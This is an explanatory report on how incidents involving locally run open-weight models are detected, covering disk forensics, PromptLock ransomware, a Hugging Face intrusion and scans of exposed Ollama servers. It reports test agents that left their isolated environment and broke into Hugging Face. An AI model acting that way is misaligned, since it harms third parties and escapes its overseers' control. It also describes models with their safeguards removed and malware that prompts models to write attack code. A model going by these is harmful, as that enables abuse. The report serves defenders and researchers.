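# Detecting and reporting incidents with AI models that run on users' own hardware

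## What nobody sees when a model runs on the user's machine

A large language model is a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file and a strong enough computer can run it. Most people instead use hosted models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which run on a company's servers while the user's device only sends questions and displays answers. But some developers also publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all done so, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An ordinary laptop can run the smaller open-weight models with free software like Ollama or llama.cpp. A model that runs entirely on hardware its user controls is called a locally run model.

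Hosted and locally run models both make mistakes, and people use both to do harm. Companies, researchers and regulators want to hear about such cases so they can stop them. They can start from the company's logs when the model is hosted, but no such logs exist for a locally run model. In that case, somebody has to notice the harm another way, work out that a model was involved, and find someone who can act on it.

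### One request to a hosted model

Suppose somebody asks a model to write an e-mail in a supplier's name saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. Both accountants and fraudsters write such e-mails, and the text alone does not show which of them is asking.

If the request goes to OpenAI through its API, the interface other programs use to call the company's models, it arrives with a key that belongs to a customer's account. OpenAI's servers run the model, return the e-mail and, by default, write an abuse monitoring log. According to OpenAI's documentation, these logs may contain the prompt, the response and data derived from them, such as the output of classifiers (programs that sort text automatically, here by type of risk). OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or other people.

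So for about a month, a record ties the text to an account. One e-mail about bank details means little, but four hundred from the same account, each in a different supplier's name, suggest misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says more generally that the intention behind serious misuse often becomes clear only when someone looks at several interactions together.

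Once the company finds a pattern, it can act on it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a hosted provider's options into five groups: blocking particular users, limiting how often they may call the model, filtering its outputs or switching off features, prohibiting certain uses, and withdrawing the model. All of these depend on customers not having the weights. When the company changes the model on its servers, every customer gets the changed model with their next request, whether or not they want it.

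Some hosted requests leave no readable log. OpenAI lets approved customers choose Zero Data Retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing them. It makes an exception for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. Under this arrangement, automatic checks have examined each interaction separately, so they would have examined the four hundred e-mails one at a time. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see an alert's category and severity but not the text. Anthropic required business customers who wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, to accept 30 days of retention, according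 to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The two companies disagree about how much they need to keep, but both insist on having some signal.

### The same request on a laptop

Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it with Ollama. Ollama is a runner, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. The prompt goes from one program to another on the same computer, and Ollama generates the e-mail. Once the model is downloaded, this works without a network connection. The request needs no account or key, no classifier checks it unless the user has installed one, and the model's developer does not learn about it.

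Records do exist, but they are on the user's own disk. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested how much an investigator could recover from it. He installed Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio on clean Windows and Linux machines, gave each ten scripted prompts, shut the machines down normally and searched the disks.

| Program and way of using it | What the searched disk records held |
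| --- | --- |
| LM Studio, chat window | All ten prompts and all the answers, with times and the name of the model |
| Ollama, typed at the command line | All ten prompts, none of the answers |
| Ollama, called by another program | No prompts in the history file |
| llama.cpp, prompt written into the start command | The prompts, in the operating system's own command history |
| llama.cpp, interactive mode | No prompts |

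In the interactive case, the prompt existed only in working memory. To recover it, an investigator would have had to copy that memory while the program was running, or hope that the system had swapped part of it to disk. The model files last longer. Ollama stores a list of cryptographic hashes for each model, which work like fingerprints. Until the user removes a model, an investigator can use its hashes to show exactly which model was on the machine. This helps with attribution, which means establishing that AI was involved in an event, which model was used, and who ran it.

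These recovery rates are good, but they come from favourable conditions. Murtuza assumed that the investigator has lawful access to the computer and that its owner has not encrypted the disk or shredded files. He also tested only one version of each program, and a later version may well store data elsewhere. A more basic problem is that somebody must already suspect the laptop before an investigator examines it, whereas an abuse team reading server logs can discover a fraud that nobody has complained about.

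Hosted models also leave traces on the user's machine. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) covers the chat logs and cache files that OpenAI's desktop program leaves behind. A hosted request can therefore leave records with both the provider and the user, while a local request leaves only the user's records, which the user can delete. Occasionally a local model becomes visible by accident. Ollama has a setting that opens it to the network, and an internet scan found 175,000 exposed Ollama machines.

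### Everyone between the developer and the person harmed

The laptop's owner may not have got the model directly from the people who trained it. Typically, OpenAI trains gpt-oss-120b and publishes the weights, then someone else compresses them to fit a smaller computer and uploads the result to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. A software company builds an office assistant around that version, and an accounting firm installs it. An employee there types the request, and a stranger at another company receives the e-mail.

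| Party | What they do | What they normally learn of a local request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Trains the original model | Nothing |
| Maker of a derivative | Publishes a modified copy, for example one they have compressed or trained further | Nothing |
| Hosting platform | Distributes the weights | That someone downloaded a copy |
| Runner maker | Writes the software that loads the weights, such as Ollama, llama.cpp or vLLM | Only what the software's telemetry sends back, if it has any |
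| Application maker | Builds a product around a model and a runner | The same |
| Deployer | Uses the system under its own authority, as the accounting firm does | Whatever it decides to log |
| User | Types the request | The prompt and the answer |
| Affected person | Bears the consequences | The harm, and seldom that a model was involved |

Telemetry is data that software sends to its maker about how it is used. One person can fill several of these roles, and somebody who runs a model at home for private purposes has no deployer above them. The order of the rows still matters, because the people near the top know how to change the model but see nothing of its use, and most of the people near the bottom see what happened but could not repair the model. Each additional stage a model passes through makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result, and tracing a derivative back to its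 parent is a task in itself.

Some locally run models are not open-weight. Apple and Google build closed language models into their phones, where people can use them through the phone's features but have no published model file to download, modify and pass on. When such a model runs only on the phone, the vendor need not see the prompt, just as with Ollama. But the vendor controls the software around the model and can replace a faulty model on phones that are online and accept the update. The vendor can therefore correct the model without necessarily seeing how it is used, whereas the provider of a hosted model can do both and the developer of a downloaded open-weight model can do neither.

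### Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities and flaws

People use "AI incident" for everything from a fatal accident to an embarrassing chatbot reply. The most widely shared attempt at a definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which proposed one in May 2024 and explained it in *Name it to tame it*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. The definition lists four groups of harm:

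- injury or harm to the health of people
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If the stranger pays the fraudster, the e-mail belongs to an incident, because "indirectly" covers the human who pressed send. If the bank stops the payment and no other harm follows, it belongs to a hazard. Nothing in the wording requires that anybody notice. An incident with a local model that nobody ever connects to a model is still an incident, only an unrecorded one. (Laws that oblige companies to report use narrower terms, such as "serious incident", with tests of their own.)

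The other two terms, "vulnerability" and "flaw", describe causes. A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker can exploit, such as a bug in a runner that lets a stranger read the computer's memory. "Flaw" has been used more loosely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, adopts a definition of flaws as conditions in a system that lead to undesirable effects or policy violations, which is broad enough to include vulnerabilities. The word is more useful if kept for unsafe, biased or undocumented behaviour by the model itself, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, whether or not an attacker is involved.

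The distinction matters because the runner maker can patch the memory bug but can do very little about the dose. Fixing that requires someone to change the weights or put a filter around them. Users do not always know where to report a problem. At one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on, a participant asked where to report model behaviour as opposed to ordinary security vulnerabilities, and added, "Unclear still."

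Whatever the cause, the same five questions show how far the news of an event travelled:

1. Who noticed?
2. From what trace?
3. Whom did they tell?
4. Did the news reach someone able to act?
5. Could anyone correct the copies already in use?

An incident with a hosted model shows how a problem can be noticed, reported and corrected. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators noticed the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. They could see this in the model's answers. The finding reached OpenAI, which restored the earlier version. This corrected every copy that mattered, because they were all on OpenAI's servers.

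People outside the company found the problem without logs, by looking at what the model wrote, and they could have done the same with an open-weight model. Hosting made a difference at the fifth question. Casper and colleagues compare the case with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it would have had no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing the old one.

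### How far the gap extends

Sources agree that developers cannot watch over downloaded models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that people can use and modify open-weight models without the original developer's oversight. Three documents from 2026, with quite different origins, go into more detail.

Casper and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, observe that hosted providers can check who their customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce rules of use, because each request passes through an interface the provider controls. They see no general equivalent for open-weight models. A developer can publish a safety filter along with the weights, but a user can switch it off with no effort. A user with some skill can also train the model to stop refusing requests. They add that when use is spread over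 many machines, neither researchers nor companies can easily study how far a model has spread or what it has done, so even a fair estimate of its harms and benefits is hard to make.

Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, has conceded much of this in a risk framework written with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that developers who release weights lose the ability to monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. A corrected version helps only where people further down the chain choose to adopt it. According to the framework, the largest models need so much computing power that few people can run or retrain them, which concentrates the direct risk among well-resourced actors. But it also points out that one such actor can strip a model's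 safeguards and republish it, and ordinary users can then download the result if their hardware can run it.

Tse and colleagues propose some substitutes for direct observation. A developer can study how people abuse comparable hosted models and infer what they probably do with downloaded ones. It can monitor the derivatives that people publish openly. Developers and platforms can also share early warnings. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that these methods don't fully make up for the lack of direct observation. The inference from hosted models seems especially unreliable, because people who expect a company to log their activity have the most reason to switch to a model that runs without logging. A developer can also delay releasing the weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model under controlled conditions, then widened access and offered it through an API,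 and only afterwards published the full weights. While the model is hosted, a developer can see unexpected uses and still change its plans, but it can't observe how people use the copies they download later.

The NIST document draws on the widest range of sources but covers this point the least. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants, reviewed 87 papers, and grouped their findings into obstacles to monitoring AI systems after release. Only one paragraph covers the effects of open-weight models, and in it a participant calls them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Two questions from the workshops are perhaps more telling, since they apply to both hosted and local models and the document leaves them open: who is responsible for remedying an incident, and who can act if monitoring finds something.

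The agreement among these three sources should not count as three separate confirmations, because Tse and colleagues cite the other two and NIST mostly records what practitioners told it. The central claim needs little evidence anyway, since it follows from how downloading works. The size of the problem would need evidence, but none of the sources estimates how many incidents with local models go unnoticed, and it is hard to see how they could.

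### Why people want it this way

Requiring local models to report their prompts is unlikely to close the gap, because many users run a model locally so that their prompts are not sent to anyone. A hospital or a law firm may hold data that it cannot send to an outside company. Murtuza, who writes about catching people who misuse local models, notes that law enforcement cannot upload case files to third parties either, which pushes investigators towards the same software. Other users need a model that works with a poor internet connection or none.

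Some people also run models themselves to be independent. Tse and colleagues mention security teams that use their own infrastructure to avoid relying on a few closed providers, and communities that adapt a model to a language the large companies neglect. Researchers often have no alternative, because some work on how models function internally requires the weights. Much of what outsiders know about flaws in models comes from people with this access, so open weights give people other than the developer a source of information, even though the developer loses a different one.

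Hosted providers do not see everything either. Tse and colleagues describe these providers' view of actual downstream use as narrow. When a company builds a tutoring service on a hosted model, the provider may see only requests under one customer's key and know nothing about the pupils. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that a developer learns how people use its model only if the deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. Users' intentions are even harder to determine. Anthropic's Clio tool finds patterns in conversations with the company's models, but the NIST authors note that it cannot establish for certain what a user meant to do with an answer.

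The log for the e-mail about bank details ends when the model returns the text, so OpenAI cannot tell from it whether anyone sent the e-mail or paid. The victim knows, and can complain to the police. If the police suspect that the fraudster used OpenAI's hosted model, they can ask the company for the account and whatever it has kept. If the fraudster used a model on a laptop, there is no company to ask, and the police have only the e-mail and whatever else the fraudster left behind.

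## PromptLock and how attacks that use local models come to light

Investigators can learn little from the e-mail about bank details beyond its text. They can learn more from malware, which is software written to do harm, because they can take the program apart. On 25 August 2025, researchers at the security company ESET found malware that relied on a language model, according to *PromptLock* (2025), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT. The researchers found it on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have many antivirus programs scan it. Security companies search these uploads for new threats.

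### What ESET found in the file

PromptLock, which ESET found and named, was ransomware, a type of program that encrypts or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money. It contained prompts for a model to write the code for this during the attack, whereas ordinary ransomware already contains that code. ESET (2025) reported that PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through Ollama's API.

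The analysts could read this directly from the program's file, without inferring it from behaviour, because the prompts were stored there as fixed text. A program that calls Ollama also has to name the model, so the request identified gpt-oss-20b. Splunk, another security company, reports the same model and runner in its analysis, *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*.

ESET published the digital fingerprints of seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows, so that other defenders could recognise those files. This helps against PromptLock, at least until somebody changes the program and thus its fingerprint. But gpt-oss-20b would still give similar answers to any other program that sent the same prompts, and OpenAI could not see those prompts or correct the copies already in use.

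### A prototype without a label

ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. That description matched what the program could do, but ESET had not seen it used in an attack. Its researchers thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work, and noted that a function for destroying data seemed to be missing. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, they knew nothing about its origin except that a user in the United States had uploaded it.

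The user was a research team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. Md Raz, a doctoral student, and his colleagues had built the program to test whether a language model could carry out an entire ransomware attack without a human directing it. Raz told CyberScoop that they had uploaded it during final testing and that it had evaded all the major antivirus products. They had not clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

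After the team got in touch, ESET added an update to its report, dated 3 September. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* dates the discovery to two days after the announcement, so ESET may have known for some days before it changed the page. The company stood by its claim to have found the first known case.

ESET could tell from the file that the program used AI and which model it used, but not who had written it or why. ESET learned this only because the authors came forward, which criminals would have had no reason to do. The find also depended on the upload, and Raz called it "a stroke of luck".

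PromptLock is weaker evidence about real attacks. The researchers had no need to hide which model they used, and SecurityWeek pointed out that the program needed several conditions that typical networks are unlikely to meet, including a running copy of Ollama.

### When a model leaves a trace

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the paper about the prototype, explains that the same program can send its prompts either to a runner or to a commercial hosted service. The researchers tested it only with open models because hosted providers block requests connected with ransomware and may cancel the customer's key or suspend the account. Their other reason was that anyone with ordinary hardware can download an open model and repeat the attack without relying on another company.

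When malware calls a hosted model, investigators therefore have someone to ask. The malware needs a key, and an analyst who finds the key can report it to the company that issued it. The company can then check whatever logs it still has and cancel the key, which stops every copy of the malware that relies on that key from getting answers. But the account may not belong to the attacker. Raz and colleagues expect that such malware could collect keys from the computers it infects, in which case the logs would lead investigators to another victim.

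With malware that calls a runner, analysts have to work from the file and from whatever the computers and networks involved have recorded:

- The prompts are often the best evidence. The model writes different code on each run, which makes the code hard for antivirus programs to recognise, but prompts stored in the file stay the same until the attacker rewrites them.
- Calls to a runner may show up in the victim's security records as an unfamiliar program contacting Ollama or, if the attacker runs the model elsewhere, as traffic to an unknown server. The runner's own history may not help, since Murtuza found no prompts in Ollama's when another program had made the requests, as PromptLock does.
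- The model's name is only a label. Whoever controls the runner can give a model file any name, and a derivative without safeguards can keep the name of its parent. A hash of the model file would be better proof, but investigators need access to the machine that holds the file.

If an attacker uses a model only to prepare, an analyst who takes the finished ransomware apart may find no prompt, key or model name, because ordinary ransomware doesn't need to contact a model. Infosecurity Magazine describes a case from Anthropic's threat reporting in which a criminal used Claude to develop and refine several variants of ransomware. Anthropic could discover the case because the criminal had done the work on Anthropic's servers. On a private machine, the same preparation would have left its records on the criminal's own disk.

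| How the attacker uses the model | What analysts can find in the malware or on the victim's network | What the company hosting the model may hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware calls a hosted model | Prompts, model name, key, traffic to the company | Prompts, answers and account |
| Malware calls a runner | Prompts, model name, calls to the runner | There is no such company |
| Attacker prepares with a hosted model | Usually nothing that points to a model | Prompts, answers and account |
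| Attacker prepares with a local model | Usually nothing that points to a model | There is no such company |

Attackers sometimes reveal their methods by leaving their own files behind. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of a hacker who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Security researchers at OALABS learned his methods when someone gave them a copy of his working directory, which he had left on a compromised machine he was using to launch attacks. This evidence did not come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so a similar directory could have exposed his methods just as well if he had run an open-weight model.

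### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that an intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its systems' security records, and it detected the intruder from a combination of signals in those records. Although it had far more to examine than a single file, it could not identify the model used in the attack.

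Staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder had touched, and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole operation. The system appeared to be built on a framework for security research, but staff did not know whether the model behind it was a hosted one that someone had tricked into cooperating or an open-weight one without restrictions. The log recorded the attacking agents' actions on Hugging Face's systems, which either kind of model could have directed.

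The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. According to its technical report, OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, with certain safeguards disabled. Contrary to OpenAI's intentions, the agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while looking for ways to solve the test tasks.

OpenAI also did not recognise its own models in Hugging Face's disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their research systems, but they did not at first connect it to the intrusion. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging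 Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models on 21 July, five days after the disclosure.

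The match came from credentials, a server name and a storage account that turned up in both investigations, not from prompts or answers. It was possible because the organisation running the models had its own monitoring, investigated the alert and was willing to compare findings. That organisation could then identify the models involved, which Hugging Face could not have done from its log.

OpenAI could also stop them, because it held the copies. By 23 July, it had shut down the work it knew of that involved the internal models and had locked their weights. On 29 July, it shut down one more version that it had found since then. Finding all the copies evidently took some effort.

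OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. By then the victim, Hugging Face, had detected the intrusion, responded to it and published an account. OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### If the model had run on a private machine

If a criminal had used an open-weight model on their own hardware to direct similar agents, Hugging Face would have had the same chance of detecting them, since it relied on its own records. It would also have had a similar log and could have reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as it did in July.

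The police could have followed the server name and the storage account. The account would not have led them directly to the attacker, because it belonged to somebody whose credentials the agents had found exposed on the internet. The server name might have been more useful, but even if it had led to the right person, investigators would have known whose machine it was before they knew which model ran on it. To identify the model, they would have needed to examine the machine or some other record that the attacker had left behind. No second company would have had an alert of its own, and after Hugging Face said that it did not know the model, the model might well never have been identified.

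That would have mattered very little for the immediate repairs, since Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials without knowing which model had been involved. But the developer of an open-weight model would not have learned that its model could do this, and could not have considered the case when deciding whether to publish the next one.

An attack by a criminal who paid for a hosted model would fall somewhere between these two cases. The company hosting the model would probably have logs, but someone would have to notice the abuse in them or tell the company where to look. Hugging Face could not have told any one company with much confidence to search its logs, because it did not know whose model it was dealing with.

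### What threat reports say about open models

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described open models as part of a current rise in attacks. Its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) discusses "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. Their makers originally designed them for authorised security tests. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the hosting company's permission.

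The agency bases this on incidents that organisations in several sectors have reported. These organisations can reasonably be expected to recognise a framework, because the NCSC finds that the current ones make a lot of noise on a network and are easy to detect. It names Artex as the most prominent and lists five others. But recognising Artex does not show which model was giving the instructions, and Martin reports no figure for the share of attacks that used open models. The evidence may not allow the NCSC to be more specific than "or".

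Other reporting supports the general trend more than it supports the claim about open models. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that private security companies are also seeing the increase. But only three weeks before the NCSC's post, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that AI was helping to uncover many vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two statements can both be true, since an attacker can use AI to exploit old weaknesses. Still, it would be unwise to infer a settled pattern from a few months of incident reports.

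For formal assessments such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026, the NCSC's analysts go beyond incident reports, combining classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. The classified intelligence could include evidence from attackers' own machines, which is often needed to tell whether they used a local model, but outsiders cannot check it. In an earlier assessment, from 2025, the NCSC considered it almost certain that most groups other than highly capable states would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. This forecast covered both kinds of model, so it would have come true whichever kind attackers chose.

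Anthropic has much better evidence, but only about abuse of its own models, because it can read those conversations. Its first year of threat intelligence suggests that AI lets attackers with little skill work at the level of much more capable ones. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that summarised the findings, warns that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other companies' models to avoid this monitoring. It concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

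Lawfare instead considers what security researchers can do with open-weight models. It judges that attackers cannot simply ask such a model to run a fully automated campaign, but that expert users can work faster and find more vulnerabilities with one. This is evidence of what is possible, but little evidence of how many criminals do it. The judgment about fully automated campaigns may also be out of date, because the hacker in Lawfare's example used models that are now well behind the leading ones, and by November the NCSC was describing attackers who combined open models with frameworks built for automation.

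### How far hosted abuse can stand in for local abuse

Tse and colleagues proposed using the abuse of hosted models to infer how downloaded ones are abused, which should work fairly well for the kinds of task involved. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic caught a criminal using Claude to scout networks, collect credentials, decide which data to steal and write extortion demands, in an operation that targeted at least 17 organisations. The NYU prototype used local models for some of the same work, such as finding valuable files and writing ransom notes. A company that prepares its defences for attacks using hosted models will therefore be partly prepared for attacks using local ones.

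Abuse of hosted models may also give some warning of attacks that use local ones. If the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, attackers will tend to do new things with hosted models first, and the companies running those models have a chance to describe the method before someone can repeat it on a private machine. The amount of warning depends on how quickly open models catch up.

Hosted companies' logs are a poor guide to how often AI is used for this kind of work. Anyone who had counted ransomware requests to hosted models in August 2025 would have missed PromptLock, because its developers deliberately avoided those models. Hugging Face's staff also switched to a local model while investigating the intrusion. They first sent the attack log to hosted models, but safety filters blocked the requests, so they ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. Their work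 was legitimate, but the hosted companies could no longer see it after the switch. Criminals run into the same filters, which gives them a reason to switch even if they aren't trying to avoid the logs.

When a company refuses a request or closes an account, it knows what the person tried to do, but not what they would have done with the answer. Someone whose local model complies can continue to the next step. Logs from hosted models may therefore contain many first attempts and comparatively few complete attacks, even if users of hosted and local models have the same intentions.

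Some capable attackers still use hosted models. The hacker in the OALABS case used them to get into at least 14 companies. The resellers that the NCSC mentions would also have few customers if attackers were satisfied with the models they could download. Some of those customers may only want a lower price, but others presumably want a stronger model and are willing to use it through someone else's account. Their activity can still appear in the hosting company's logs, but under someone else's name.

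A better estimate would need evidence that does not depend on who hosted the model. Working directories like the one OALABS obtained would be a good source, because an attacker's own files can show the use of both hosted and local models. With enough of these directories, researchers could estimate how often attackers use each kind, though only among attackers careless enough to leave their files where others could copy them.

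## An internet scan that found 175,000 exposed Ollama machines

Attackers seldom leave their files where others can copy them, but researchers can also search the internet for runners that accept requests from anyone. In January 2026, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reported 175,108 machines with Ollama exposed in this way. SentinelLABS is the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. It ran the search with Censys, a company that maps what is connected to the internet. The researchers didn't need a victim or malware to start from, because they could send each machine a request and see whether it replied.

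### The setting that opens Ollama to the network

Ollama receives requests through a network address, even when the program sending them is on the same computer. By default it uses 127.0.0.1, an address that every computer reserves for connections to itself, so other computers cannot reach Ollama. Somebody who wants to run a model on a powerful desktop and use it from a laptop has to change this default. They set the OLLAMA_HOST option to 0.0.0.0, so Ollama accepts requests from every network the computer is connected to.

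If Ollama is set to accept connections from other machines, anyone on the internet can reach it on a rented cloud server with a public address and no firewall. A home router usually blocks incoming connections unless somebody has configured it to allow them, so exposing Ollama at home often takes two changes, one to Ollama's settings and one to the router's.

Ollama has no password check of its own, so anyone who can reach it can use it. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), users have been asking for one since October 2023. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code, but Ollama's founder rejected it and suggested using a proxy, a separate program that checks who is sending a request before passing it on. He argued that users need different kinds of authentication and that Ollama should concentrate on answering requests. LeakIX, which runs a search engine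 for exposed systems, calls this negligence because most people who follow the quick-start guide will never set up a proxy. Its scan found 12,269 installations without any authentication, but could not count the owners who had set up a proxy as the founder suggested.

### What a scanner can learn

A scanner sends the same short requests that ordinary programs send to Ollama.

| What the scanner asks for | What it gets back |
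| --- | --- |
| The main address | Confirmation that Ollama is running |
| The version | The version number, which shows whether the program has known bugs |
| Installed models | Each model's name, size, hash, compression format and date of last change |
| Running models | Which models are in use at that moment |
| Details of one model | Its prompt template, its capabilities and sometimes its standing instructions |

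*Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one machine's list of models. It contains two versions of Llama 3.1, one with "uncensored" in its name, both installed or changed within two hours of each other on the same day in April 2025. The list also includes the models' hashes, which investigators can normally get only from the computer itself.

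But these replies do not show what anyone has asked the models. Some other runners expose more. A study in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, found that one request to an exposed llama.cpp server returns the text of prompts.

### What the 293 days of scanning found

SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for 293 days and recorded 7.23 million observations of machines in 130 countries. Of these machines, 36% appeared only once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 machines, account for nearly 76% of all observations. The total of 175,000 therefore includes both servers that were reachable for months and computers that may have been reachable for only an afternoon. It may also count some computers twice, since scanners usually identify a machine by its internet address, and home internet providers change these addresses from time to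 time.

Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families, and 48% of the machines had a model in the same compressed format. SentinelLABS warns that a weakness in how such models process text could affect a large share of the machines at once.

Over 48% of the machines advertised tool calling, which means that a model can generate requests for actions such as running code or reading a file. SentinelLABS considers tool calling on a machine that strangers can reach the most serious risk it found. However, a separate program has to offer the tools and carry out the requests, and the scan data on tool support doesn't show whether the owner has connected one.

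At least 201 machines, about one in 870, had standard instructions for the model to drop its safeguards. The true number may be higher, because the researchers saw only the instructions that Ollama returned. The count is also a poor measure of how many owners wanted an unrestricted model, because they can instead download a derivative that no longer refuses requests. Hou and colleagues found numerous machines with models labelled "uncensored".

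The scan is good evidence of which machines were exposed, which models they had installed and how they were configured. It doesn't show who used a machine, what they used it for, or whether anyone was harmed. A novelist, a security researcher and a fraudster might all install the same uncensored model, and a scan would list the same model for each of them. In the OECD's terms, an exposed machine might be a hazard, but the scan alone is not enough to classify it as an incident.

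### Why the counts differ so much

Other researchers have found between about 1,100 and more than 150,000 exposed copies of Ollama. Much of the difference comes from how long they looked. Xu and colleagues, cited in *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), counted every address seen over 362 days and reached a total close to SentinelLABS's. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covers a single day and reports a far lower number. Others, including Hou and colleagues (2025) and insecurestack in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), took their figures from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

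| Source | Period | Exposed copies of Ollama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hou and colleagues | Entries in FOFA, April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS | Total over 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | Entries in Shodan, April 2026 | More than 25,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | Total over 362 days | 152,137 |

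A honeypot is a decoy machine that researchers set up to look exposed so they can record who contacts it. Censys suspected honeypots when over 70% of the Ollama machines in Amazon's largest network each appeared to offer at least 49 services, which real servers seldom do. Removing machines with more than 45 services halved its total. SentinelLABS does not mention a similar filter, so its 175,108 machines may include honeypots, whose lists of models can be entirely made up.

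Censys also sent two harmless questions to the remaining 10,600 machines, and only about 1,500 answered either one. Some of the others may have been too slow. Even so, a machine that lets strangers list its models will not necessarily answer their prompts.

The counts are weak evidence of growth. insecurestack notes that a Shodan search by Cisco Talos found only 1,139 machines in September 2025, and argues that better indexing cannot explain a 22-fold increase by April. But Censys found 21,100 that same September, so most of the apparent increase could be machines that Shodan could not yet identify.

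### The machines a scan cannot see

None of these counts would include the fraudster's laptop with the e-mail about bank details. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and a person with something to hide has no reason to change that. The scan would also miss the hospital that runs a model to protect its patients' data, if the hospital has configured the machine correctly.

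The scans can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse, because that would require the number of harmful uses and the total number of uses, and a scan provides neither. Researchers also can't treat the exposed machines as a representative sample of the rest, since they probably include a higher share of servers and careless owners. Strangers may abuse exposed machines more than private ones, while the owners of exposed machines may abuse them less than other owners do, and nobody knows the net effect.

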